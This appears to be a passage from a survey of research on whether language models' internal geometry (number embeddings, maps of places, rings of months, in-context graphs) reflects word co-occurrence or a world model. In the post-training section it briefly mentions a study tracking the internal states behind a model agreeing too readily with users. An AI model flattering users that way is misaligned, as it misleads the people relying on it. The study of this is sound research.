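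*Planting a Latent Variable in Natural-Looking Text* (Jerpelea, 2026) used text closer to ordinary language. Jerpelea had Gemma 2 2B write 400,000 short documents while pushing its hidden states in one of eight unrelated directions. The active direction changed every 20 tokens or so, always to one of its two neighbours on a ring of eight. The text looked fairly normal. Jerpelea then trained a transformer with 110 million parameters from scratch on this text.

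A probe recovered the belief state about the active direction with R² of 0.49. It named the right direction 58% of the time, while a reader who fully knew the process would be right 76% of the time. The average vectors for the eight directions also formed a ring in the right order. Some of this could have been an artefact, because just after a switch the network may still carry traces of the previous direction, which is always next to the current one. Jerpelea therefore repeated the test on text from before the first switch in each document. The ring no longer appeared in the leading principal components, but a ring pattern in the correct order still explained 38% of the variation among the eight averages, more than any of the other 2,519 possible orders. In a network trained on text where the direction could jump to any of the other seven, that order explained no more of the variation than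 most others did.

This is good evidence that a hidden variable's dynamics can shape the geometry of a concept, but it doesn't show that the network learned more than pair counts. Words favoured by neighbouring directions would appear near each other more often than words favoured by opposite ones, so the co-occurrence theory presumably predicts a ring here too.

Searching for hidden variables directly is difficult in natural text because nobody knows what the true ones are. Levinson (2026), in *Finding Belief Geometries with Sparse Autoencoders*, looked in Gemma 2 9B for groups of features whose activity fills a triangle or a higher-dimensional equivalent, as beliefs about three or more alternatives would. Levinson found 13 candidates. In five of them, but in none of three randomly assembled groups, position within the shape predicted the next token better than any single feature did. One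 of the five seemed to track whether a passage was in the first, second or third person. It was also the only one where pushing the model towards a corner of the shape changed its text as expected more often than in the random groups. Levinson calls the evidence preliminary.

### Scene words and spoken words

*The Mechanistic Emergence of Symbol Grounding in Language Models* (Wu, Ma and colleagues, 2026; first appeared in 2025) directly compared a network's learning with co-occurrence counts. Symbol grounding is the connection between a word and what it refers to. The study used transcripts of conversations with young children that include notes on what was happening at the time. Every word had two unrelated tokens, one for the notes and one for speech, so a network had to learn that "book" in the notes and "book" in speech go together.

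Suppose a network reads a note that a child asked for a new book, followed by the spoken words "I love this". If it has connected the noun in the note with the same noun in speech, it should find the spoken "book" less surprising than if the note had mentioned a toy. Wu and colleagues called this difference in surprise the grounding information gain and averaged it over 100 common nouns. For each noun, they also counted the 512-token stretches of training text that contained both its note token and its speech token.

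Early in training, these counts explained a growing share of the differences in gain between nouns. Later their share fell, although the average gain kept rising. This happened in transformers and in Mamba-2, a state-space model that passes information along the text in a compressed memory. In LSTMs, the counts explained more and more of the differences, but the gain barely grew.

The transformer also had attention heads that carried information from the scene word to the point where the spoken word was due. Switching these off raised the average surprise from 4.77 to 5.62, while switching off the same number of other heads had almost no effect. In a version with photographs instead of notes, the transformer again made the connection, and the explanatory power of the counts again peaked early and then declined.

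Wu and colleagues conclude that co-occurrence cannot fully account for grounding. Their result is evidence against the simple view that the network just memorises which tokens appear together. But the share explained by co-occurrence counts could also fall because the network eventually learns the connections for rare nouns well too. The remaining differences between nouns then need not follow their counts, even if the network learned every connection from co-occurrence. The measure is also crude, since it ignores word order, the distance between tokens within the stretch of text and how often they would appear together by chance. In the main experiment, the scene is itself text, so whatever the network learned about it was some statistic of the transcripts.

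### The Platonic representation hypothesis

Another way to investigate whether models learn about the world is to compare models trained on different kinds of data. *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Huh, Cheung et al., 2024) proposes that networks trained with different data and objectives are converging on "a shared statistical model of reality". The name refers to Plato's allegory of the cave, in which prisoners see only the shadows of real things. Images and texts are the shadows here, and under the hypothesis a large enough network trained on either would recover the same structure behind them.

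Huh and colleagues compared language models with image models using pictures from Wikipedia and their captions. For each picture-caption pair, they listed the pairs whose pictures had the closest vectors in the image model and the pairs whose captions had the closest vectors in the language model, then measured how much the two lists overlapped. The overlap was greater for language models that predicted text better. The researchers suggest that fewer representations work for many tasks than for a few, so models that learn more tasks are more likely to have similar representations. They also suggest that larger networks are more likely to contain the best solution.

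The theoretical argument for the hypothesis is closer to the corpus view than the hypothesis's name suggests. It concerns an idealised learner whose dot products match the pointwise mutual information of events in the world, the same quantity that word2vec approximates for words. *The Representational Alignment Hypothesis* (2026) notes that the argument assumes each sensor records every event one-to-one, which makes the co-occurrence statistics identical in images and text. Real captions leave out most of what a picture shows. *The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) describes a more modest reading of the hypothesis, in which models converge on a statistical model of whatever generates their observations. That reading is compatible with learning from corpus statistics.

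The evidence for convergence has also weakened. *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Gröger, Wen and Brbić, 2026) showed that popular similarity scores rise with network size even when the networks' vectors are unrelated. Wider layers raise measures such as CKA when there are few inputs. Deeper networks offer more pairs of layers to compare, and researchers often report the best-matching pair. Gröger and colleagues corrected for both effects by shuffling which inputs corresponded and recomputing each score in the same way, including the choice of the best pair. After this correction, the trend towards overall similarity largely disappeared. Language and image models still agreed significantly on which items are neighbours, but not on how far apart those neighbours are.

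Even the agreement on neighbours is limited. In *Proving and Improving the Platonic Representation Hypothesis with JEPAs* (October 2026), Balestriero and LeCun reported that the large language model Qwen2.5-72B scored 0.154 against a leading image model on Huh and colleagues' test. This means the two models share, on average, about one and a half of each item's ten nearest neighbours among 1,024, compared with 0.1 by chance.

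Balestriero and LeCun attribute the shortfall to next-token prediction itself. A joint-embedding predictive architecture (JEPA) learns by giving similar vectors to two views of the same thing. They prove that, under idealised conditions, JEPAs trained separately on images and on captions learn the same arrangement of vectors up to a rotation, provided that each pair of views comes from two independent observations of a scene. Two people's captions of one photograph, for example, share the scene but not the choice of words. Next-token prediction in effect pairs the beginning of a document with its continuation, which has the same author, wording and style. A network trained on such pairs will use some of its dimensions for features of the writing, which have no counterpart in an image.

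They tested this on image captions from the web. A JEPA trained on pairs of captions scored 0.109 after 21.6 million training samples, while next-token prediction on the same corpus needed 900 million, 42 times as many, to reach 0.111. With 900 million samples, a JEPA with only 109 million parameters scored 0.184, higher than every language model they tested.

The comparison doesn't quite hold information equal, because which two captions describe the same image is a fact about the world that the captions alone don't provide. But it fits the view that language models learn the statistics of the text itself, including much that concerns only how people write.

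### Agreement in predictions

Different models' predictions are much more alike than their internal vectors. *The information geometry of large language models is shared, learned, and controllable* (Picozzi, September 2026) compared ten models with between 70 million and 7 billion parameters, including transformers, state-space models and recurrent networks. For each model, Picozzi measured the Fisher–Rao distance between its next-token distributions for every pair of contexts. This distance depends on the angle between the square roots of two sets of probabilities. The rank correlation between models' distances averaged 0.88, compared with 0.62 for distances between hidden states in the middle layers.

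Low-order counts explain little of this agreement. At least 98% of it remained after Picozzi controlled for the best predictor based on counts of short strings. The distances between language models' final hidden states also correlated at 0.39 with those in an image model trained without any text, and 84% of that association remained after controlling for how often words co-occur. These results are some of the clearest signs that ordinary language models learn more than pair counts, though the controls remove only the statistics that Picozzi measured.

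Picozzi also trained three kinds of network on eight pairs of artificial languages. The languages in each pair had the same token frequencies and were equally unpredictable, but had different rules for which tokens could follow which. The distances between the networks' output distributions depended almost entirely on the language rather than the architecture. One would expect this of any network that predicts well, and it doesn't show how the networks arrange their hidden states.

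Better models also make predictions more like people's. Picozzi compared the meanings of people's completions of 512 sentence openings with those of completions by Pythia models. The average squared distance fell from about 0.34 for the 70-million-parameter model to 0.30 for the 2.8-billion-parameter model. People produced the training text, so a model would improve on this test whether it came closer to the statistics of their writing or to the habits behind it.

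## What else besides the corpus changes a model's geometry?

Picozzi's experiment showed that different kinds of network make similar predictions after training on the same text, but it did not show whether they arrange their vectors alike. Fu, Zhou and colleagues (2026) tested this directly for number embeddings in *Convergent Evolution*. They trained four kinds of network on the same 10 billion tokens of educational web pages and compared their embeddings of the numbers from 0 to 999.

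### One corpus, four kinds of network

The networks were a transformer, an LSTM and two newer recurrent designs, Gated DeltaNet and Mamba-2. The LSTM had 232 million parameters, and the others had just over 300 million each. The tokenizer gave every number up to 999 its own token, so each number had a single embedding.

Fu and colleagues first looked for repeating patterns by taking the thousand embeddings in numerical order and measuring the Fourier power at each period. The power at period 2, for example, is high if the embeddings of even numbers differ on average from those of odd numbers. Every network had peaks at periods 2, 5 and 10, as did static embeddings and all the released language models they examined. Even a list of how often each number occurs in the corpus had these peaks, presumably because people write round numbers more often than others.

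They then trained linear probes to read a number's remainder from its embedding. (The remainder after division by 10 is just the last digit.) They scored the probes with Cohen's kappa,

κ = (accuracy − 1/T) / (1 − 1/T)

where T is the number of possible remainders. Kappa is 0% for guessing and 100% for a perfect probe.

| Source of the embeddings | κ, division by 2 | κ, division by 10 |
| --- | --- | --- |
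| Transformer | 96% | 85% |
| Gated DeltaNet | 95% | 78% |
| LSTM | Chance | Chance |
| Number frequencies alone | Chance | Chance |

The LSTM had more power at period 10 than the transformer did, but a probe could not tell which numbers ended in 7.

### Why a periodic signal is not enough

Fu and colleagues prove that strong periodic signals can be useless to a linear probe. Their construction gives each number a one-entry embedding,

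e(n) = A·(remainder of n) + B·(number of whole Ts in n)

With T = 2 and A = 1, the first ten numbers get these values:

| Number | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| B = 0.1 | 0 | 1 | 0.1 | 1.1 | 0.2 | 1.2 | 0.3 | 1.3 | 0.4 | 1.4 |
| B = 3 | 0 | 1 | 3 | 4 | 6 | 7 | 9 | 10 | 12 | 13 |

In both rows, the odd numbers average exactly 1 more than the even numbers. The power at period 2 depends only on this gap, so it is the same in both. In the upper row, a cutoff at 0.7 separates odd from even. In the lower row, odd and even numbers alternate along the line, and the best cutoff classifies only six of the ten correctly. With a thousand numbers, it would classify 501 correctly.

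A periodic signal is still necessary. If there is no power at period T or its harmonics, all the groups of numbers have the same average embedding, so logistic regression, the kind of probe Fu and colleagues used, fits the data best when it gives the embedding no weight. A cutoff might still do slightly better than chance if the groups are lopsided.

In many dimensions, separating the groups requires a direction along which they differ from each other more than the numbers within each group do. When numbers were grouped by last digit, the highest ratio of between-group to within-group variation along any direction was about a hundred times smaller in the LSTM than in the transformer. The LSTM's periodic signal was large, but it lay in directions where numbers with the same last digit also varied a lot.

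Adding residual connections, a small change to the architecture, removed much of the difference. A residual connection adds a layer's input to its output, so information can bypass the layer. Transformers have these connections, but Fu and colleagues' LSTM did not. When they retrained the LSTM with residual connections, κ rose to 85% for division by 2 and 39% for division by 10. Using four layers instead of 12 had made no difference.

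This is strong evidence that the corpus alone does not determine the geometry of embeddings. It is weaker evidence against the claim that any network that learns its text well enough ends up with the same geometry. The LSTM and the transformer each use one set of vectors as both embeddings and unembeddings. If they had made identical predictions, the algebra of the identifiability theorem would make one network's vectors a linear transformation of the other's, apart from a shift. One could then, in principle, convert the transformer's probe into a probe for the LSTM. The probe's failure on the LSTM therefore suggests that the two networks also predicted differently, and someone who holds that claim could reply that the LSTM had not learned the text well enough. The probes also read only the embeddings, so the LSTM might still have computed the last digit in a later layer.

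### Which parts of the text matter

Fu and colleagues also kept the transformer fixed and removed different kinds of information from its training. In some runs, they blocked attention between segments of text so that only a few numbers could influence one another. In others, they cut the text into short windows. In the most drastic runs, they altered the numbers themselves.

| Change to the training | κ, division by 10 |
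| --- | --- |
| None | 85% |
| At most eight numbers per segment | 77% |
| Windows of 64 tokens | 72% |
| At most two numbers per segment | 53% |
| Windows of eight tokens | 52% |
| One number per segment | 45% |
| Windows of two tokens | 41% |
| Runs of numbers swapped in from other documents | 29% |
| Every number replaced by a random draw with the same overall frequencies | Chance |

The peaks at periods 2, 5 and 10 remained after every change, including the last. The frequencies of the numbers are enough to produce these peaks, but whether a number's last digit can be read from the model depends on both the surrounding words and the other numbers nearby, and neither fully accounts for it alone.

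Fu and colleagues then trained two of these transformers further on addition. The one first trained on the original text learned much faster than the one first trained on text with randomly drawn numbers, although both started with the same peaks.

Static embeddings from the same corpus reached 29% with word2vec and 27% with a method based on pointwise mutual information. The transformer did better than both even when each segment contained only one number, so it extracted more from the text around a number than these pair-based methods did.

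The same caution could apply to Karkada and colleagues' waves for months and years, which are also periodic patterns. Fu and colleagues leave open whether days and months can have these waves without being linearly separable.

### Optimizers, tokenizers and number systems

The optimizer is the rule that turns each step's corrections into changes to a network's parameters. Fu and colleagues compared AdamW, a standard choice, with a newer optimizer called Muon. For the last digit, the transformer scored 85% with Muon and 72% with AdamW, while Gated DeltaNet scored 78% and 70%, respectively. Mamba-2 did better with AdamW, scoring 80% against 77% with Muon. The peaks hardly changed. With the text and architecture fixed, the optimizer still affected how readable the last digit was, though far less than the choice between an LSTM and a transformer did.

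Fu and colleagues also trained transformers from scratch on nothing but addition. If the numbers have up to nine digits, the tokenizer splits them into groups of three, and each group of the answer is a sum modulo 1,000. For example, 700 + 600 leaves 300 in the last group and carries 1 to the next. The network therefore has to solve a problem that wraps round. Both optimizers led to the same peaks and nearly perfect probes for division by 2, 5 and 10. When the embeddings were projected onto a circle, the numbers clustered by last digit like the hours on a clock.

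If no sum exceeds 999, each number is a single token and nothing wraps round, so the examples would look the same if the arithmetic were modulo 1,111. The periodic patterns then varied with the optimizer and the random seed, and the last digit stayed unreadable. With one of the two seeds, both optimizers fitted every training sum but produced different patterns. AdamW's network later learned to solve new sums with that seed, but never did with the other. The difference between the two optimizers' patterns is stronger evidence against the strong claim than the LSTM result, because the networks had the same design and fitted the same data perfectly.

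A tokenizer belongs partly to the corpus and partly to the learner, because developers choose it but it determines the sequences whose statistics the network learns. On sums with up to six digits, a tokenizer that split numbers into groups of three digits produced the usual peaks and readable remainders, but one that made most numbers single tokens produced neither.

The number base also matters. In base 10, probes could read the remainders after division by 2, 5 and 10, and in base 15, after division by 3, 5 and 15. In base 16, the probes failed and the peaks appeared at arbitrary periods. Fu and colleagues attribute the difference to whether arithmetic modulo the base splits into independent problems. Arithmetic modulo 10 splits into modulo 2 and modulo 5, and modulo 15 into modulo 3 and modulo 5, but modulo 16 doesn't split because 16 is a power of 2.

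Many of these differences disappear among large models. Fu and colleagues tested eight released models with between 124 million and 671 billion parameters, including transformers and state-space models. In all of them, κ was at least 98% for remainders after division by 2, 5 and 10. For division by 7, κ was at or near chance in seven models but reached 84% in the largest, DeepSeek-V3. None of the eight was an LSTM, and their corpora differed, so this comparison doesn't show whether scale alone would have removed the differences.

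### Lookup tables and maps

The ambiguity in the addition data was partly about sums that the networks had never seen. In *Deep sequence models tend to memorize geometrically; it is unclear why*, Noroozizadeh, Nagarajan and colleagues (2026) studied a case with no pattern to discover, where a network has to memorise everything. The data are the links of a graph, which is a set of points with some pairs joined. Given the name of one point, the network has to predict a point linked to it.

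There are two quite different ways to store the links. In associative memory, each point has a more or less random vector Φ, and a separate matrix W works as a lookup table:

score of v after u = Φ(u)ᵀ W Φ(v)

where W is a sum with one term for each link. The vectors themselves contain no information about the graph. In geometric memory, there is no lookup table, and the score is simply Φ(u)·Φ(v). Linked points must then have similar vectors, and the vectors form a map of the whole graph.

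A network that memorised only which months are next to each other could store them as a lookup table, with twelve links among twelve scattered vectors, or as a map, with the months arranged in a ring. The ring would place January nearer to March than to July, although the training examples never pair January with either. Both methods would answer every training question correctly.

To find out whether networks memorise links as a lookup table or as a map, Noroozizadeh and colleagues used a path-star graph, which has a hub and many separate arms of equal length. Some training examples gave the links, in both directions. Others gave the point at the end of an arm, and the network had to produce the route to it from the hub. The first step is the hard part, because each point after it has only one continuation. A network with a lookup table has to find that step by tracing the arm backwards,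 which takes up to ten lookups. Training gives no feedback on the intermediate lookups, so the time needed to learn to chain them should grow exponentially with the length of the arms. A network with a map only has to pick the neighbour of the hub that lies closest to the given end point.

The researchers trained transformers and Mamba networks on the links plus the first step for 75% of the arms. On graphs with as many as 50,000 points, the networks found the first step for the remaining arms with up to 100% accuracy. The vector for the end of each arm was also closer to that of its own first point than to those of other arms' first points, as on a map. The same kind of network fails at this task even on tiny graphs if the links are in the prompt instead of in its parameters.

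### Why a map?

Noroozizadeh and colleagues tested several obvious explanations for why networks form maps rather than lookup tables, and none of them worked. Maps formed even when the researchers trained networks on the links alone, so training on route-finding isn't necessary. The networks also had room for a lookup table, since the remaining layer learned one when the researchers froze the embeddings of small networks at random values. Lookup tables were easier to find, taking two training steps on small graphs where maps took about a hundred. Nor are maps much more compact, since a lookup table for a sparse graph such as a ring or path-star needs at most about twice as much information.

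They found a partial explanation in a simpler network whose only weights are embeddings that also serve as unembeddings, so it cannot store a lookup table of the usual kind. Its embeddings line up with the leading eigenvectors of the graph, a tendency called spectral bias. The graph's links can be written as a matrix with 1 for each linked pair and 0 elsewhere. Raising this matrix to the tenth power counts the ten-step routes between each pair of points and raises each eigenvalue to the tenth power. On a ring of twelve points, the wave with one cycle has an eigenvalue of 1.73 and the wave with two cycles has an eigenvalue of 1, so after ten steps their ratio is 243 to 1. The patterns that vary slowly across the graph therefore contain most of the information about distant points.

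In the static embeddings of months, such patterns stood out partly because the vectors had too few entries to hold the rest. A lack of entries can't explain the simple network's result, since it used only two dimensions for a ring even though each vector had 100 entries, more than the number of points. Each training step changes the embeddings by the product of the embeddings and a matrix of coefficients that depends on the current errors. Weak patterns gradually fade from the embeddings, while the coefficients stop acting on the strong ones, so the product shrinks to zero and learning stops. Noroozizadeh and colleagues have only partly proved this.

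The architecture also affects which map appears. A network that uses the same vectors at both ends, with no layers between, scores every point highest with itself, although no point links to itself. Networks with more layers or separate unembeddings can correct this by adding patterns with negative eigenvalues, which alternate from one point to the next. These patterns put linked points far apart and points two links apart close together. On a ring of twelve, one pair of these patterns also forms a circle, but neighbours on it are five links apart. The same links can therefore produce rings in two different orders, depending on the network. When the researchers added links from each point to itself, the alternating patterns usually disappeared. Even when they remain, a suitable probe may still recover the ordinary order from other directions.

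The distances on these maps follow from the links in the data, but a lookup table that stored no distances would have fitted the data equally well. The bias toward maps therefore came from the learner, as did the separate tracking of processes that Shai and colleagues found. Different learners seem to share this bias, since maps also formed in Mamba and in simple three-layer networks. This could help explain why models with different designs have similar geometry.

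The main open question is why training moves deeper networks from a lookup table towards a map when they can store both. The transformers' maps were less tidy than the simple network's. Noroozizadeh and colleagues suspect that a transformer mixes the two kinds of memory, but they can't yet separate them in a network with many layers. They used small and medium-sized networks and purely symbolic graphs, so it is uncertain how far the result applies to facts in ordinary text.

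### Shapes that come from the prompt

Context can also change a trained model's geometry without changing its parameters, as when it moved Gemma's vector for "May" onto the circle of months. In their paper *ICLR*, Park, Lee and colleagues (2025) produced much larger changes in Llama-3.1-8B. They are a different group from the one that studied hierarchies in Gemma.

One study placed common words with unrelated meanings, such as "apple", "sand" and "math", at random on a square grid. The prompt was a long list of words from a random walk on the grid, so each word was a grid neighbor of the one before it. The study averaged the model's hidden states for each word over the last 50 tokens. As the list grew longer, the first two principal components of these averages took the shape of the grid. When the words were arranged in a ring instead, the averages formed a ring. In one ring example, "apple"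 and "orange" were close together in the sixth layer, as their meanings would suggest, but by the 26th they were almost opposite each other, as they were on the ring.

Park and colleagues measured the change with a quantity called Dirichlet energy:

E = Σ A_ij · |h_i − h_j|²

where h_i is the average vector for word i, and A_ij is 1 if the two words are neighbours on the graph and 0 otherwise. The energy is low when neighbours have similar vectors. It would also be zero if all the vectors were identical, but the separate positions in the plots rule that out. The energy reached its minimum shortly before the model's predictions of the next word began to improve rapidly. If the vectors minimise the energy without collapsing, their first two principal components are the slowest patterns on the graph, the same kind of pattern that appears when a network memorises links in its parameters.

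The result for weekdays was different, because the model already arranged them in a ring. Park and colleagues put the days in a new circular order that separated the usual neighbours. The first two components kept the usual order, and the new ring appeared in the third and fourth. With enough context, the model's predictions still followed the new order.

The ring in the third and fourth components might not come from the prompt, because the ripples in an ordinary circle can look similar. In the wave with two cycles a week, the days lie on a ring in the order Monday, Friday, Tuesday, Saturday, Wednesday, Sunday, Thursday. If the new order happened to be this one, those components could form the ring without the prompt. The only evidence of the prompt's effect would then be that the ring becomes clearer as the prompt gets longer. The experiments with unrelated words don't have this problem.

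*Language Models Struggle to Use Representations Learned In-Context* (2026) replicated the basic effect, although the structure formed early and then deteriorated for some combinations of model and graph.

The researchers invented these graphs, so the shapes can't be copied from the training corpus. They still reflect the statistics of a text, but that text is the prompt. Karkada and colleagues suggest that the model computes which words occur together in the prompt and then does something like the factorisation that produces static embeddings. Their theory predicts distortion at the borders of a grid with edges, and the borders of Park and colleagues' grids do look distorted. Park and colleagues attribute this to frequency, because a random walk visits the middle of a grid more often than its edges. Under either explanation, the topology comes from the prompt, which the model processes using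 a general method it learned from the corpus during training.

### Training after pretraining

Most people use models that developers have trained further. This further training often begins with mid-training, which continues next-token prediction on selected text. Supervised fine-tuning then trains the model on examples of good answers. In reinforcement learning, the model writes its own answers, and training makes those that earn a high reward more likely.

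Reinforcement learning seems to change the overall geometry very little. *PRISM* (2026) compared hidden states before and after reinforcement learning in three models, including hybrids of attention and Mamba. Their similarity, measured by linear CKA, was above 0.998 for all three models and all three kinds of input. Mid-training had changed the geometry much more, in ways that depended on the model and the input.

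A CKA this high doesn't guarantee that every small shape survived. Suppose ten directions each contain 9.9% of the variation in a model's vectors, and the plane with the circle of months contains the remaining 1%. If training scrambled that plane completely and changed nothing else, CKA would fall only to 0.9995. Scores based on nearest neighbours depend less on the directions with the most variation. *RL's Razor* (2025) used one such score on random Wikipedia paragraphs unrelated to the new task, and found a similarity of 0.94 between the original model and the versions trained with reinforcement learning. Supervised fine-tuning changed the geometry more.

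Studies using other methods found the same contrast between supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. *Why Does Reinforcement Learning Generalize?* (2026) looked for features that two versions of a model share and those that only one has. Supervised fine-tuning created many features that were almost unique to the new version and suppressed many of the old ones, while reinforcement learning left most of the old ones in place. *Rewriting or Reweighting?* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) tracked the internal states behind two faults, getting stuck in repetition and agreeing too readily with the user. For each fault, the study found a small set of directions that captured most of the variation in these states, then measured how far the directions turned during training. Supervised fine-tuning turned them substantially, while reward-based training mostly kept them and changed how often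 the model entered those states or how strongly the states affected its output.

These results could mean that new text changes a model's geometry more than new rewards do, which would fit the view that geometry comes from text. But the comparisons don't isolate the effect of text, and reinforcement learning may also change the model's behaviour less because it starts from answers the model already tends to give. Small changes in output don't guarantee similar vectors, as Nielsen and colleagues proved, but training that moves a model's existing parameters only a short way is unlikely to rearrange its vectors much.

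Reinforcement learning does change some of a model's geometry. *Tracing the Representation Geometry of Language Models from Pretraining to Post-training* (2025) followed a version of Llama-3.1-8B through supervised fine-tuning, training on pairs of preferred and rejected answers, and reinforcement learning. Each stage changed the effective number of dimensions differently. *Capsule Lens* (Tang, Saini and colleagues, 2026) found more local changes. It described the region that each concept's vectors occupy by a central direction, the widest angle from that direction and a range of lengths. During reinforcement learning on mathematics problems, most regions hardly changed, but a few became more concentrated in particular layers.

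The regions are a rough description. In one Qwen model, about 95% of new examples of a word fell inside that word's region, but regions for human-labelled categories of meaning distinguished members from non-members only slightly better than chance. The regions also can't show whether a loop has survived, because a ring and a filled disc can have the same centre, width and range of lengths.

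## Does finding a concept inside a model show more than word associations?

Most reports of maps, timelines and emotions inside language models come from linear probes. When a probe can predict the latitude and longitude of places it was not trained on, researchers often conclude that the model represents where places are. They disagree about whether the information in the hidden states amounts to a model of the world or only reflects which words tend to appear together.

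### Places and dates in Llama 2

In *Language Models Represent Space and Time*, Gurnee and Tegmark (2023) asked whether language models learn "an enormous collection of superficial statistics" or representations that reflect the real world. They tried to extract a literal map of the world from Meta's Llama 2 models, and concluded that the models do represent the world.

They collected six sets of names and recorded the hidden state at the last token of each name. They scored predictions with R², which is 1 for perfect predictions, 0 for those no better than always guessing the average, and negative for worse ones.

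| Names | Number | Probe predicts | R², Llama-2-7B | R², Llama-2-70B |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Places worldwide | 39,585 | Coordinates | 0.88 | 0.91 |
| Places in the United States | 29,997 | Coordinates | 0.80 | 0.86 |
| Places in New York City | 19,838 | Coordinates | 0.22 | 0.36 |
| Historical figures | 37,539 | Year of death | 0.79 | 0.84 |
| Songs, films and books since 1950 | 31,321 | Release date | 0.79 | 0.89 |
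| News headlines, 2010–2020 | 28,389 | Publication date | 0.56 | 0.75 |

Gurnee and Tegmark concluded from several further results that this was more than surface statistics. Probe accuracy rose through the first half of the layers and was higher in larger models. Replacing the linear probe with a small neural network hardly helped. Asking the model for the location in the prompt also made little difference, although putting ten random tokens before the name reduced accuracy. Probes worked fairly well on kinds of place missing from their training data, such as natural landmarks. Some individual neurons had weights pointing in nearly the same direction as the probe, and their activity varied with location or date, even though training on text had never given them a coordinate to match. Gurnee and Tegmark call this the basic ingredients of a world model, but say it doesn't amount to a model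 of how the world changes.

They also identified a weakness in their own argument. Suppose the hidden states contained only a label for each place's country, with all the labels equally different from one another. A probe could still give each label a weight equal to that country's average latitude, placing every city at the centre of its country. The map would then come from the coordinates in the probe's training data, since the model would not contain one.

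To test this, Gurnee and Tegmark trained probes with one country left out at a time. For each place, they measured error as the share of other places whose predicted positions were closer to its true position than its own predicted position was. Guessing would give an error of 0.5. For the largest model, leaving out a place's country raised the error from 0.07 to 0.16. The probe usually put the missing country in the right direction from the others but at the wrong spot. For historical figures, leaving out a century raised the error only from 0.115 to 0.119. Gurnee and Tegmark consider this weak evidence that the models represent position itself, because labels for larger regions could produce the same result.

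### The same probes on static embeddings

Barenholtz repeated the tests on worldwide places and historical figures, using static embeddings from GloVe, word2vec and a similar method called fastText instead of hidden states. Each name's vector was the plain average of its words' vectors. Barenholtz kept the same kind of probe and the same split between training and test items.

| Source of the vectors | R², coordinates | R², year of death |
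| --- | --- | --- |
| Static embeddings | 0.50–0.59 | 0.42–0.57 |
| Pythia-2.8B | 0.76–0.79 | 0.70 |
| Llama-2-7B | 0.88 | 0.78 |

About half the variation in coordinates and dates can therefore be predicted from fixed word associations, without a network processing the name. Some of these associations can be identified in GloVe, where the names of eastern places are closer to British spellings such as "learnt" and "organising", and those of western places are closer to American universities such as Purdue. The names of southern places are closer to "dengue" and "Mozambican". The correlation between a name's similarity to a single word and its latitude or longitude can be as strong as 0.45.

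Gurnee and Tegmark knew that earlier researchers had found geographical information in word statistics. One of the papers they cite reports that the text of *The Lord of the Rings* encodes the layout of Middle-earth, a place that exists only in text. They set the earlier research aside because it covered only a few hundred well-known cities and found fairly weak correlations. They did not test static embeddings on their own data.

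### What the language models add

Llama does much better than static embeddings, so Barenholtz examined what the extra accuracy consists of. A predictor given only a place's country, which always predicts that country's average coordinates, reaches an R² of 0.96 for latitude and 0.97 for longitude, higher than Llama's. A predictor given only the century of a person's death reaches 1.00 after rounding, because the dates span almost 2,800 years and errors of a few decades barely lower R². A high R² on these datasets therefore requires little more than sorting names into countries and centuries.

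Within countries, Llama's predicted order correlated with the true order at 0.35 for latitude and 0.23 for longitude, compared with 0.06 and 0.05 for GloVe. Within centuries, no representation's correlation exceeded 0.12. Replacing each of Llama's predictions with its average prediction for the right country raised the R² from 0.88 to 0.93 for latitude and 0.94 for longitude, so the within-country detail added little accuracy. Barenholtz concludes that Llama's advantage is mostly in coarse sorting, which richer word associations would also improve.

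Another of Barenholtz's results suggests that Llama has more fine detail than these correlations indicate. Barenholtz removed everything in Llama's hidden states that could be linearly predicted from a place's country, then trained a new probe on the remainder. This probe ordered places within their countries with correlations of 0.55 and 0.53. The original probe had missed much of this detail, presumably because its score depended far more on getting countries right. When Barenholtz also removed whatever the static embeddings could predict, the correlations fell only to 0.46 and 0.39, so most of this detail was not a linear copy of what static embeddings contain.

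Llama-2-7B still scored 0.80 on the places in the United States, where sorting by country cannot help. Sorting by state could explain much of that score, and Karkada and colleagues found a rough map of the states in static embeddings. But Barenholtz did not test static embeddings on the American places, the New York places, the artworks or the headlines. Those four datasets cover small areas or short periods, so they would best test whether the models' advantage goes beyond coarse sorting.

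Most of Llama's advantage comes from what its layers compute. The size of its vectors, which have 4,096 entries while the static ones have 300, explains little of it, because cutting them to 300 principal components lowered Llama's R² for coordinates only to 0.86 and 0.87. Averaging the input embeddings of all of a name's tokens, which no layer has yet processed, gave scores close to those of the static embeddings.

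### Vectors for places and people

An average of word vectors can't distinguish Paris in France from Paris in Texas, so Barenholtz also tested Wikipedia2Vec, which gives each Wikipedia article its own static vector. Wikipedia2Vec learns each vector by predicting which words appear around links to the article and which other articles it is linked with.

| Source of the vectors | R², latitude and longitude | Median error | R², year of death | Median error |
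| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GloVe, averaged over the name | 0.48, 0.55 | 3,480 km | 0.54 | 175 years |
| Wikipedia2Vec words, averaged over the name | 0.61, 0.66 | 2,879 km | 0.65 | 150 years |
| Wikipedia2Vec article | 0.79, 0.79 | 2,448 km | 0.80 | 109 years |
| Pythia-2.8B | 0.77, 0.81 | 1,192 km | 0.74 | 124 years |
| Llama-2-7B | 0.89, 0.90 | 758 km | 0.82 | 84 years |

These figures cover only the 89% of places and 63% of people that have an article vector, and every method does better on these. On dates, the article vectors outperform Pythia, and their R² is statistically indistinguishable from Llama's.

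The same R² can hide a considerable difference in precision. On places, the article vectors match Pythia's R², but their typical error is twice as large. R² depends on squared errors, so a few very large ones can lower it a lot. Pythia must therefore place most names much more accurately than the article vectors do, while making some worse mistakes. Llama's typical error is about the distance from London to Zurich, while the article vectors' is about the distance from London to Moscow.

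The comparison also favours the article vectors. Each is already matched to the right place or person, whereas a transformer has to work out from the name alone which one is meant. The vectors were also trained on Wikipedia, which Gurnee and Tegmark used in assembling their list of places. Barenholtz acknowledges both points and treats the result as an existence proof that fixed associations are enough for most of a probe's success when the right place or person is supplied.

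### Two ways to read the evidence

Barenholtz argues that successful decoding can't establish that a language model has a world model, but doesn't claim that language models lack one. The results support this argument, because if a table of averaged word vectors passes a test, passing it can't show that a network has built anything beyond word associations. Barenholtz calls the results from these static vectors a lower bound on what associations can do, since averaging discards word order and a language model could use the same kind of information far more thoroughly.

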